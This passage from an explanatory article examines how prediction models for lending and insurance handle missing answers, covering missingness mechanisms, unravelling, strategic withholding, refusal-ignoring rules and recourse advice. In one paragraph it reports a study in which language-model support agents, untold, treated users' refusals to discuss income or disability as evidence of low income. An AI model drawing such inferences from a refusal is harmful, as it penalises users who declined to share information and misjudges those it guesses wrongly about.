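A missingness indicator, M, keeps everyone in a single model. In a simple version, the score is a + b × income + c × M, and the lender can fill in any constant for missing incomes because the fitted value of c compensates for it. Fitted separately to each age group, this equation gives withholders the correct 14% and 27%. However, using one c for everybody assumes that a missing income changes the score by the same amount whatever else is on the form. If it doesn't, the model needs further terms that combine M with the other variables.

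Some decision trees handle missing values without filling them in. At each split, they send the blanks to whichever branch improves the predictions. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes another approach, which penalises a tree for relying on values that are often missing, but acknowledges that adding indicators to mark missing values may predict better when the blanks are informative.

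Averaging over the missing values aims at the missingness-unconditional target instead. The model makes a prediction for each value the blank could hide and weights it by that value's probability:

P(Y | obs) = Σ P(Y | obs, mis) × P(mis | obs).

If the lender takes the weights from people of the same age who answered, it gets 50% for younger withholders and 69% for older ones. Under MNAR, these match neither the unconditional chances (40% and 60%) nor the chances conditional on withholding (14% and 27%).

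### Five simulated scenarios and one hospital

To test the framework, Catoire and his co-authors simulated an outcome with two continuous predictors, one of them incomplete. They varied the share of missing values from 0 to 70% and used 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for testing each time. All the models were linear. The table compares the methods that use the pattern of missing values (pattern submodels, and imputation or averaging with indicators) with multiple imputation and averaging without indicators.

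| Scenario | Do the targets coincide? | Methods that use the pattern | Methods that ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. MCAR | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| 2. MAR | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| 3. MNAR, but blanks add nothing about the outcome once all predictors are known | Only for complete records | Close to the conditional target | Missed both targets |
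| 4. MNAR, with neither special condition | No | Close to the conditional target | Missed both targets |
| 5. MNAR, but blanks are unrelated to the missing value once the outcome and other predictor are known | No | Close to the conditional target | Close to the unconditional target |

In scenarios 3 to 5, the best conditional prediction had a lower error than the best unconditional one because the pattern of missing values added information. The lender's MNAR version resembles scenario 3, since income alone determines who repays.

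The results were less clear in the records of 678 real patients brought to a Bordeaux trauma centre, 147 of whom had severe injuries. Information on low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others, so missing values were clearly informative about severity. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228 and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299.

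Catoire and colleagues suggest that the indicators did badly because the models had no terms combining them with the predictors. But predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170. Only the pattern submodels beat that, and only slightly, so the comparison is weak evidence for any of the three methods. The submodels' advantage also came mostly from the 424 patients with complete records. For 15 patients who lacked two particular measurements, the submodels did worse than multiple imputation (0.343 against 0.236), probably because a model trained on so few people is unreliable.

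### When the pattern of blanks changes

A missingness-conditional model relies on blanks meaning the same thing in new data as they did in the training data. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a change in the missingness mechanism while the relationship between the true values and the outcome stays the same. A lender could cause such a shift by redesigning its form.

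Suppose the lender trains its models under the MNAR rule, and applicants then start withholding their incomes under one of the other two rules. The table shows the number of wrong decisions among the 250 withholders. The second model ignores the blanks and uses the overall repayment rates for each age group, 40% and 60%.

| Mechanism when the lender uses the model | Missingness-conditional model | Missingness-unconditional model |
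|---|---|---|
| MNAR, as in training | 50 | 100 |
| MCAR | 125 | 100 |
| MAR | 140 | 100 |

The conditional model refuses every withholder in all three rows. This is the best policy in the first row, but it does worse than using age alone in the other two. After the shift there would still be 250 blanks, but the fall in average stated income from $60,000 to $55,000 or $54,000 might alert the lender.

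*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) reports a similar reversal with 20,000 simulated patients. Models were scored on how often they ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, with guessing scoring 0.5. Because blanks were informative, a model with mean imputation and a missingness indicator scored 0.699, better than the 0.663 of a model with no missing data. When values instead went missing by chance, the indicator model's score fell to 0.541, while multiple imputation scored 0.663.

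Using a model can change what a missing value indicates. Groenwold gives the example of doctors who measure cholesterol only in patients they are worried about, so a missing measurement indicates low risk. Once doctors learn that the model uses this pattern, they may order the test differently, which makes a missing measurement less informative. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* therefore calls for constant monitoring and revision of models that use missing indicators. Loan applicants have a stronger reason to adapt than doctors. If they learn that leaving the income box empty leads to refusal, those who earn $80,000 will probably fill it in.

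Zhou and her co-authors prove that a shift in missingness leaves the best prediction unchanged if blanks depend only on variables that are never missing and the model has the missingness indicators. Moving from the lender's MCAR version to its MAR version is one such shift. Without the indicators, even blanks that occur by chance can cause problems. At one US healthcare provider, only 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received one. The records did not distinguish an unrecorded vaccination from no vaccination, so adding a question to the intake form would have immediately changed the data. Zhou and her co-authors show that in such cases an unadjusted linear model can do arbitrarily worse than predicting the average for everyone.

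The comparison by Salvador and colleagues suggests that shifts in missingness reduce accuracy on real data too. In 36 datasets where the share of missing values differed between training and testing, standard imputation methods kept 69% to 70% of the accuracy achieved with complete data. The method that learned imputation and prediction together kept 82%. It did best when missingness rose sharply, for example from 30% to 70%, and usually did worse than the best standard method when missingness rose only from 10% to 30%. Part of the overall drop in accuracy came simply from testing with more missing values.

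### Outcomes the lender never sees

The model learned from 1,000 people who all received loans. Lenders rarely have repayment outcomes for everyone who applies, because they normally find out whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies decisions like these, where the decision determines which outcomes become known.

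Whether the lender can learn about withholders therefore depends on its old rule. With the cut-off at $52,000, the lender approved all 250 withholders using naive imputation, so it would have seen 200 of them default. If the cut-off had been $65,000, both filled-in averages would have been too low, so the lender would have refused every withholder and had no outcomes to show that 50 would have repaid.

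With the new model, the lender also stops getting evidence about the people it refuses. It approves only the 450 people who state an income of $80,000, and all of them repay. Its records therefore show no bad loans and don't reveal the 50 eligible people it refused. If the mechanism shifted to MCAR, wrongful refusals would rise to 125, but the repayment record would still be perfect.

Checks for unequal treatment run into the same difficulty. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. If the lender measures this only among approved applicants, the rate is 100% for each group whatever it does. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that equal results among accepted people don't guarantee equal results overall. Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are good enough for people the lender refused.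 For some measures, the resulting error in the gap between two groups is

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average prediction error among its refused members. Their algorithm encourages the decision-maker to approve a wider range of applicants so that it can learn about them. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system that could see every outcome.

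### Lowest average loss and the individual

Le Morvan's guarantee concerns the average loss over everyone, which can fall even when results get worse for some people. The 50 eligible applicants who withheld their income got loans under the income cut-off, but the model refuses them, so the best available prediction is worse for them than naive imputation. Whether the lender may penalize them for withholding their income is a separate ethical and legal question.

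The predictions are accurate. About 14 of every 100 younger withholders would repay, as the model predicts. But M is the same for every withholder, so it does not help the model distinguish high earners from low earners among withholders of the same age.

Minimizing average error also does not necessarily lead to the best decisions, because one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. A lender that considered a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval would approve anyone with more than a 25% chance of repaying. Using the same predictions, it would approve the 110 older withholders and refuse the 140 younger ones. It would make 100 wrong decisions instead of 50, but it would refuse 20 eligible people, all of them younger, instead of 50.

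## Whether silence may count against a person

In the lender's MNAR version, the most accurate model refuses all 250 people who left their income blank, including 50 who earn $80,000 and would have repaid. Apart from their ages, the model has no other information about them. Whether the lender may count the blank against them depends partly on privacy and consent, and partly on what applicants do once they know that blanks count.

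### The case for counting a blank

The argument in favour has three premises:

1. A lender may refuse people who probably won't repay.
2. People who leave their income blank probably won't repay.
3. Anyone who would repay can avoid refusal by stating their income.

Ignoring the blanks can also lose the lender money. If it goes by age instead, it approves the 110 older people who withheld their income, of whom 30 repay and 80 default. Suppose a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $1,000. The lender then loses $80,000 − $6,000 = $74,000 on this group. To recover this from the 450 people who stated an income of $80,000, it would have to charge each of them about $164 more, so people who answered the question would subsidise people who didn't.

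Each premise has exceptions. The law already stops organisations from using some accurate predictors. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) notes that only five factors may affect a US health insurance premium: location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and cover for dependants. The claim that withholders rarely repay is true in the MNAR version (20% do, against 60% of people who answer), but in the MAR version they repay as often as others their age. And some people who would repay don't know their income or can't prove it.

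### The case against

The opposing argument is based on what the lender told its applicants. If the form describes the income question as optional, people who skip it have the lender's permission to withhold their income. A model that infers a low income from the blank recovers part of the information they withheld. If they can also be denied the loan for leaving the question blank, they were not free to skip it.

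A defender of the model could reply that inferring something about a group is different from finding out a person's income. The lender learns that 80% of withholders earn $30,000, but not which ones. Leemann and colleagues appeal to a "right to reasonable inferences", proposed by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, which would rule out invasive inferences from unrelated facts that happen to be predictive. That right applies more clearly to their example, a health insurer that guesses people's fitness from whether they installed its app, than to a blank income box, which is directly about income.

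The inference can also harm people it is wrong about. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had language models act as support agents that remembered earlier conversations, while another model played users with profiles taken from US census records. Users in the two lowest income bands declined to discuss their income 7 percentage points more often than other users. After a refusal, the agent's next guess shifted towards low income, so it was right more often for low-income users and wrong more often for others. The same happened with disability, unemployment and lack of health insurance. Nobody had told the agents to treat a refusal as evidence. The users were simulated, so the refusal rates may not match those of real people.

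*Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) notes that consent under EU data protection law must be "free". But a lender may not need consent if it needs the income figure to decide on a contract the applicant has asked for, and it can then make the question compulsory. The argument against penalising blanks is therefore much stronger when an organisation has told people they need not answer. For instance, the notice that tells US credit applicants they need not disclose alimony and child support would do little to protect them if a lender marked down everyone who relied on it.

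### How silence comes to mean the worst

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) traces the claim that good applicants can protect themselves by answering back to two 1981 economics papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Both found that if the person receiving the information is sceptical of silence, everyone ends up revealing what they know, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose a lender sets each applicant's credit limit equal to its best estimate of their income. Equal numbers of applicants earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. They can prove their income at no cost, and all want the highest possible limit. The lender gives anyone who stays silent the average income of the silent group.

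| Incomes of people still silent | Limit for silent people | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $60,000 | People on $80,000 and $100,000 |
| $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 | $40,000 | People on $60,000 |
| $20,000 and $40,000 | $30,000 | People on $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |

Each time the best-paid people in the silent group disclose their incomes, the average income of those who remain falls, which gives the next best-paid a reason to disclose. By the end, the lender knows even the incomes of people who never disclosed them. Nobody was forced to answer, but this is a weak kind of consent, because people earning $40,000 end up with a limit $20,000 lower than when everyone was silent.

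Unravelling is also the lender's best answer to the problem of the 50 eligible withholders. Once those 50 fill in the box to avoid refusal, everyone who still leaves it blank will earn $30,000, so refusing them all will be correct.

### What stops the process

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) summarises two standard obstacles to unravelling. Disclosure may be costly, or the lender may be unsure whether a silent person has the information.

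First, collecting payslips takes time, and some people hate revealing what they earn. If disclosing is as unpleasant as losing $15,000 of credit, people on $60,000 or more still disclose, as in the table. But when the credit limit for silent people reaches $30,000, the process stops, because someone on $40,000 would be left with the equivalent of only $25,000 by disclosing and so stays silent.

If the lender had instead assumed from the start that silent people earn $20,000, the person on $40,000 would compare $25,000 with $20,000 and disclose. Only people on $20,000 would stay silent, so the lender's assumption would turn out to be correct. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove more generally that full disclosure remains possible as long as nobody would do worse by paying the cost and disclosing than by being taken for the lowest type. When several outcomes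 are possible, they argue for the one that treats silence most generously, because everyone who would benefit from that reading has a reason to propose it. If the withholders in a lender's records turn out to have low incomes, that may be partly because the lender has always treated them as if they did.

The other obstacle is doubt about whether people could have answered. Suppose there are 20 applicants at each of the five incomes, disclosure is free again, and four people at each income have no documents to prove what they earn. These 20 people have an average income of $60,000. If the 32 people with documents who earn $20,000 or $40,000 also stay silent, the average for all 52 silent applicants is about $41,500. This is above $40,000, so none of the 32 has a reason to disclose, but everyone with documents who earns $60,000 or more has one.

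Low earners benefit here because the lender can't tell them apart from people without documents. The people without documents lose out, and the four who earn $100,000 get a limit of $41,500. In the model by Bertomeu and colleagues, someone who can't prove a figure has an infinite cost of disclosure, so the same equations cover people who can't disclose and people who find it costly. The model also lets the cost vary from person to person without the receiver knowing it. When they fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs varied considerably. If applicants' costs vary in the same way, a blank could mean a low income or an unusually strong dislike of being asked.

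Unravelling also depends on how people interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a piece of information from another. Players withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Naive imputation repeats this mistake by treating someone who won't answer as an average person. Repayment records provide the missing feedback, so a model trained on them no longer treats silence as favourably.

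### Pay history as a test case

Several US states forbid employers to ask job applicants about their previous pay, but applicants can still volunteer it. *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2020) reports a survey of Americans in the labour force in which 25% always disclosed their salary, 17% never did and 58% complied with the ban. *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2024) suggests that well-paid workers have a reason to disclose and that employers who realise this could draw conclusions about everyone else. In its surveys from 2019 and 2021, 28% volunteered their pay even where employers couldn't ask, and another 47% would do so if enough rival candidates did.

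This looks like unravelling that has started but not finished. Women reported greater drawbacks to disclosure, especially psychological and cultural ones, and were more likely to stay silent even if others disclosed. So if employers count silence against everyone equally, then among people with the same pay, they will penalise more women than men.

Employers do count silence against job candidates. For *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) had hundreds of recruiters evaluate over 2,000 applications, randomly varying whether candidates disclosed their salary. Recruiters drew negative conclusions about the quality and bargaining position of candidates who stayed silent. Agan and colleagues report that recruiters penalised silent women less than silent men, which could offset some of the difference in how much disclosure disadvantages each group. An automated lender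 would make a similar allowance only if its data and rules made that possible.

One person's disclosure can also affect other people. In a theoretical market studied in *The Source of Data Value* (2026), customers can share data with sellers or buy anonymously. Those who strongly prefer one product tend to stay anonymous, so the seller can raise the anonymous price. As a possible remedy, *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) considers letting buyers decide in advance whether a seller may use another person's data to set their price. In its model, this does at least as well as either unrestricted use or a complete ban. Buyers choose using public facts, so the seller learns nothing new from a refusal. By contrast, people who skip an income question usually know their income, so their refusal can reveal something about it.

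### Withholding once people know the rule

Silence can be penalized too heavily, but people can also benefit from withholding information. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of US college applicants who take both main admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took one test. If it accepts people with a high ACT score and no SAT score, it also has to accept those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they can leave out the low one.

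A rule removes this incentive if hiding a value can never improve the result. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call such a rule truthful. If x is a full record and x′ is the same record with some values removed, a truthful rule f satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(x′).

One of their methods, hill-climbing, trains several models. Each model requires particular fields and rejects anyone who leaves any of them blank. Applicants get the best result among the models whose required fields they completed. Another method is a logistic regression that codes every field so that a higher value can only raise the score and a blank counts as zero.

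They tested these methods on credit data from four countries. They used four variables, deleted 20% of the values at random, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. Then they compared accuracy when applicants reported everything they had with accuracy when applicants hid whatever would hurt them.

| Data | Separate model for each pattern of blanks: honest, then strategic | Mean or most common value filled in: honest, then strategic | Hill-climbing, either way |
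|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8%, 54.5% | 79.6%, 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1%, 50.8% | 66.3%, 58.0% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0%, 51.1% | 71.4%, 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5%, 59.0% | 67.0%, 61.8% | 64.8% |

Separate models work under any fixed missingness mechanism, but here the mechanism changes in response to the models. Applicants can in effect choose the model that gives them the best result, and in two countries the separate models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Imputation was more accurate with four variables, but only because the filled-in values often looked unfavourable. With all the variables in the Polish data, imputation's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 50.7%.

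These are worst cases because the tests assume applicants know the rule and exploit it perfectly. A lender might try to prevent this by keeping its rule secret. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) modelled applicants who have to guess the current rule from past ones, and showed that secrecy can make the decision-maker's errors worse.

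Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their truthful rules, which give people no reason to withhold data, may still hurt people who have more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if one person could get credit with an empty form, anyone could get it by leaving the form empty.

### Ignoring the refusal

Leemann and colleagues want the opposite protection, in which an organisation learns nothing from a person's refusal to share data. In their example, an insurer has compulsory data about each customer, b (state and type of plan), and an optional fitness score, z. Customers who share the score want the insurer to use it. Those who don't share it will accept a less accurate price, but don't want to pay more merely because they refused.

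The protection, which they call Availability Inference Restriction, has two parts. For people who withhold z, the prediction must be some function g(b) of the compulsory data alone. This isn't enough by itself, because the insurer could fit g only to people who withheld, and their average cost would then reflect the refusal. So the second part limits how accurate g may be for them:

E[loss of g(b) | M = 1] ≥ E[loss of f*(b) | M = 1],

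where f* is the best model that uses only the compulsory data and learns from everyone. A model that beats f* on this group must have used something its members didn't provide. It is an unusual requirement, since it forbids predictions for being too good.

Among all rules that meet it, Leemann and colleagues prove that the following has the lowest average loss, measured here by squared error:

- if z is withheld, predict E(Y | b);
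- if z is shared, predict E(Y | b, z, M = 0).

This rule is called Protected User Consent. It ignores the refusal when making predictions for people who withhold the optional information, but takes the decision to share into account for people who provide it. On average, its predictions can't be worse than those made without the optional question, so the insurer still has a reason to ask. If the data are missing at random, an ideal ordinary model already follows the rule, because the refusal contains no extra information.

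Such a model is trained on the original records plus a copy of every record that contains the optional value, with that value removed. In one example, three customers live in New South Wales and have the basic plan. Treatment cost $3,000 and $5,000 for the two who shared their fitness scores, and $64,000 for the one who did not.

| Fitness score | Cost | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | $3,000 | Original |
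| 92% | $5,000 | Original |
| Blank | $64,000 | Original |
| Blank | $3,000 | Copy |
| Blank | $5,000 | Copy |

From the one blank record, an ordinary model predicts $64,000 for the next customer of this kind who refuses to answer. The copies bring the number of blank records to three, and the model then predicts their average, $24,000. The insurer would have predicted the same amount had it not asked about fitness. With many optional questions, there are too many possible copies to use them all, so the method samples records, giving more weight to those with more optional answers, and deletes each optional answer with a 50% chance.

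With the copies added, the lender's blank records cover everyone in each age group. Each of the 360 younger people who stated an income gets a copy with the income left blank. Together with the 140 real blanks, that makes 500 records, of which 200 show repayment. The predicted chance of repayment rises from 14% to 40% for a younger withholder and from 27% to 60% for an older one. The lender refuses all 140 younger withholders and approves all 110 older ones, and 100 of these decisions are wrong. It would make the same decisions if it kept the more accurate predictions of 14% and 27% but treated a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful approval.

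The rule does not help the 20 eligible people among the younger withholders. It stops the lender from treating them as typical withholders, but the lender still treats them as typical younger applicants.

### What the protection costs

Leemann and colleagues tested their method on eight real datasets. For three of them, the table shows how often people who withheld the optional value got a favourable prediction.

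| Prediction task | Optional value | Model without the optional value | Ordinary model | Protected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Blood glucose | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Reoffending within two years | Number of prior offences | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | Education | 13.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |

In the data on reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, the ordinary model cut favourable predictions by 18 percentage points, and the protected rule restored them. Filling the blanks with the mean or median instead of zero hardly changed the ordinary model's results, so a different imputation would not have protected the defendants.

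The researchers deleted optional values themselves and made unfavourable ones more likely to disappear, which created the pattern that the ordinary model learned. Only two of the eight datasets had naturally missing values, and those concern a water treatment plant and horses with colic. The experiments therefore show that the method removes a penalty when there is one, but not how large the penalty is for people who really refuse to give information.

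The cost in accuracy for the reoffending data falls almost entirely on the people the rule protects.

| Wrong predictions about | Model without the optional value | Ordinary model | Protected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared | 42.0% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| People who withheld | 44.5% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Everyone | 42.9% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| Everyone, if people share only when it helps them | 42.9% | 36.7% | 40.9% |

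Overall, protection lowers performance by about one percentage point, or four when people withhold strategically. The second figure probably overstates the ordinary model's advantage, because the researchers retrained that model on data in which people had hidden unfavourable values, but didn't let them change what they withheld after the model had learned to penalise blanks.

The method can also overshoot and reward silence. When Leemann and colleagues limited the decision trees in their models to four levels, 80.0% of people who withheld their prior offences got a favourable prediction, compared with 65.8% without the optional value. This happened because models this simple couldn't fit the copies properly.

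### Two protections that conflict

Under a truthful rule, silence never helps, so the rule must treat people who stay silent at least as badly as those who reveal the worst value. Protected User Consent treats silent people as average. A rule can do both only if the optional value makes no difference to the prediction, and then there is no reason to ask for it. Leemann and colleagues accept that some people will do better under their rule by saying nothing. They argue that a truthful rule forces everyone to share, and that an organisation that wants this should make the question compulsory.

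How much the conflict matters depends on whether applicants change their behaviour. The table shows the number of wrong decisions among the lender's 1,000 applicants. The last column assumes that applicants know the rule, can prove their income at no cost and care only about getting the loan.

| Lender's rule | Applicants behave as before | Applicants respond to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every blank | 50 | 0 |
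| Ignore the refusal and judge blanks by age | 100 | 200 |
| Never ask about income and judge everyone by age | 400 | 400 |

If the lender ignores refusals, the 120 older people who now report earning $30,000 will leave the box empty too, and the lender will approve all 200 older low earners. The 20 eligible younger people who now withhold their income will answer and get their loans. The lender still does better than if it had never asked. This agrees with a further proof by Leemann and colleagues that their rule remains the best available when people withhold strategically, provided the organisation must treat those who withhold as it would have without the optional question.

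Refusing every application that leaves income blank gives a far better result in the last column, but the zero there assumes that everyone can and will answer. Each eligible person who can't document irregular pay, or who values privacy more than the loan, adds one wrongful refusal that would never appear in the lender's repayment records. The rule would in effect make the income question compulsory, and applicants who believed the word "optional" would find out only when the lender refused them.

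## Deciding without relying on one filled-in value

A lender that refuses a loan may also tell the applicant what to change to get one. This advice, called algorithmic recourse, is meant to identify the easiest change to the applicant's record that would lead the model to approve the loan. A filled-in income can make the advice wrong even when the filled-in value doesn't affect the original decision.

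### Advice based on the wrong income

*Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented applicant aged 32, with a master's degree and two existing loans, who wants to borrow money for a new car. The applicant earns $30,000 but leaves the income box empty, so the lender fills in the average, $66,000. The model would refuse the loan at either income. Paying off one existing loan would reverse the refusal at the filled-in income of $66,000, but not at the applicant's real income of $30,000.

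A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender approves anyone with

income in thousands of dollars − 20 × number of loans ≥ 40.

| | Score now | After paying off one loan | After paying off both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in income, $66,000 | 26 | 46 | 66 |
| True income, $30,000 | −10 | 10 | 30 |

Both records start below 40, so the lender refuses both, but the filled-in record is 14 points short and the true one is 50 points short. An imputed income can therefore be good enough for the decision but useless for the advice, because the advice depends on how far the score is from the cut-off and the decision depends only on which side it falls.

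Suppose the applicant pays off one loan and applies again. The lender refuses them again if they now state their income, but if they leave it blank, the program fills in $66,000 and approves them. Kanamori and colleagues warn that the new loan may be more than the applicant can repay.

Other problems arise when imputation changes the first decision. If the filled-in income leads to a wrongful approval, the lender gives no advice at all. If it leads to a wrongful refusal, the lender tells someone who already qualifies to make changes they don't need. For a linear model with one value replaced by the mean, Kanamori and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared difference between the advice given, â, and the best advice, a*:

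E‖â − a*‖² ≤ (b²σ² + γq) ÷ ‖β‖².

Here b is the model's weight on the missing variable, σ² is that variable's variance, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. We write q for the chance that imputation changes the decision, and γ for the average squared score of the people whose decision it changes. Even if imputation never changes a decision (q = 0), the first term remains.

### Advice that works for most plausible incomes

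Kanamori and colleagues propose using multiple imputation instead:

1. Draw 100 plausible sets of values for the blanks.
2. For each possible change, count how many of the 100 completed records the model would then approve.
3. Recommend the cheapest change that works for at least 75 of them.

In symbols, the method chooses the change a that minimises the cost c(a), subject to

(1/N) Σ 1[h(x̂ₙ + a) = approve] ≥ ρ,

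where x̂ₙ is the nth completed record, h is the model, N is 100 and ρ is 0.75.

Suppose that 55 of the 100 incomes drawn for the car buyer are at least $60,000 and 80 are at least $40,000. Under the simple rule above, paying off one loan works for 55 draws and paying off both works for 80, so the method recommends paying off both. This advice is safer, but it still fails someone who earns $30,000. The 75% refers to the share of draws for which the advice works, and Kanamori and colleagues have no theoretical result linking it to the chance that the advice works for the real person.

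The researchers tested the method on five public datasets with three kinds of model. They compared it with one method that based its advice on a single imputation and a robust method that accepted only changes that worked for every draw. When they deleted one to three values completely at random, advice based on a single imputation worked much less often than advice from the other two methods. Following the robust method's advice always took more effort on average than following the new method's, and in one test it took 3.59 times as much.

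For the MAR and MNAR tests, the researchers used credit data on people the model expected to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. They deleted the incomes of people above the median age (MAR) or above the median income (MNAR), and the methods ranked in the same order as before. But the MNAR test hid only high incomes, which imputation tends to underestimate, and the car buyer has the opposite problem. The researchers also deleted values only from the people receiving advice. A real lender would have to learn what incomes are plausible from the applicants who answered, and under MNAR their incomes differ from those of the applicants who didn't.

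The table shows the advice for one person in the MAR test.

| Basis for the advice | Recommended change | Cost | Does it work for the real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 3 fewer payments over 90 days late | 3.00 | Yes |
| Mean income filled in | Use of available credit down by 49 percentage points | 2.75 | No |
| Must work for every draw | Use of credit down by 36 points and 3 fewer late payments | 5.42 | Yes |
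| Must work for 75% of draws | 3 fewer payments over 90 days late | 3.00 | Yes |

The cost measures how far a change would move someone relative to other people in the data. The lowest-cost change that would work for this person has a cost of 3.00, so advice with a cost of 2.75 was bound to fail. Here, "work" means only that the change would alter the decision. A person can't undo three late payments and has to wait for them to drop off the record.

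Raising the required share of draws above 60% hardly improved the advice, and above 90% the recommended changes became much more demanding. The best setting varied from person to person, and the method was slower than its rivals. Kanamori and colleagues also tested XGBoost, which can handle blanks without imputation, but the advice still worked less often as more values went missing. In one credit example, the right advice was to raise an outside risk score by 20 points. When one other value was missing, the recommendation became four changes, including lowering that score by 6 points, and they would not have worked.

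Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, call this the only earlier method designed for incomplete records. They deleted values completely at random from data about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant, then compared the method with nine others. Five of the methods were robust, meaning they were designed to give advice that still works after small changes, for example to the model.

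| Median share of advice that worked for the true record | One value missing | Three values missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robust methods | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Other methods | 71.3% | 58.9% |

The multiple-imputation method did about as well as the robust ones, but its recommended records were the least realistic of all. Nine of the ten methods always gave advice that worked for the filled-in record, so a developer who tested them only on filled-in records would have found nothing wrong. Leofante and colleagues add that advice may make no sense for an incomplete loan application, because the lender's rule may produce no decision to reverse.

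Applicants usually know their own income, so a lender could also give advice that depends on it. Under the simple rule, it could tell the car buyer that paying off one loan is enough for someone who earns at least $60,000, and paying off both is enough for someone who earns at least $40,000. A person who earns $30,000 would learn that neither is enough, without revealing their income. With several blanks, though, such advice would soon become too complicated to follow.

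### Decisions that don't depend on the missing value

The same approach works for the decision itself. If every plausible income leads to the same result, the lender can decide without knowing which one is true. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, give an example in which a lender approves anyone with

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0,

where each variable is a score between −1 and 1. The lender knows only each applicant's job score.

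| What the lender knows | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A: job 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Approve |
| Applicant B: job −0.9 | −1.9 | 0.1 | Undecided |
| Applicant B: job −0.9, location 1.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 | Refuse |

Applicant A doesn't have to reveal anything else. Applicant B reveals a location but can keep their income private, because the result would be the same whatever their income is.

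In general, Tran and Fioretto let the decision-maker stop asking once some decision d satisfies

P(decision = d | values revealed so far) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the chance of error it will accept. Until then, their algorithm asks for one value at a time, choosing the one it expects to reduce uncertainty about the decision the most. In a credit dataset, many people didn't have to reveal any sensitive values, and most had to reveal no more than two.

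If δ is zero, the decision is the same whatever the missing value is, so the missingness mechanism doesn't matter. This is the one-person version of the bounds on population averages. If δ is above zero, the decision-maker needs probabilities for the missing values. Tran and Fioretto estimate these from other people's data, which is reasonable for a question the system hasn't asked yet. Once somebody has refused to answer, using the same estimates means assuming MAR.

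This approach does not help the hypothetical lender, whose rule uses only income. It could help the card issuer described earlier when an applicant's debts are small, but the issuer would still need a reason to rule out very low incomes.

### How often the draws agree

When plausible values lead to different decisions, the lender can at least record how many lead to each decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of imputation methods, argues that the variation between plausible values can be as important as average accuracy, and that people who don't see it may be overconfident in the filled-in data. For an older applicant who withheld their income in the lender's MAR version, the lender could record that about 60 of 100 plausible incomes lead to approval, which the single entry "Income: $60,000" would not show.

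The accuracy of the share depends on the draws. *Marformer* (2026), which presents a model for predicting missing values, explains that under MNAR a prediction also requires knowing the missingness mechanism. In the MNAR version of the lender example, draws based on the applicants who answered overstate the chance that an applicant who didn't answer is eligible.

The lender can test how much this matters. Let k be the odds that someone who withheld their income earns $80,000, divided by the odds that a respondent of the same age does.

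| k | Younger withholders who earn $80,000 | Older withholders who earn $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (MAR) | 50% | 69% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 53% |
| 1/6 (true value in the MNAR version) | 14% | 27% |

The lender can't calculate k from its own records, but it can work out that most older withholders are eligible only if k is above about 0.44. If it has no good reason to believe k is that high, it shouldn't treat 69% agreement as evidence for approval.

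### Prediction intervals for people with blanks

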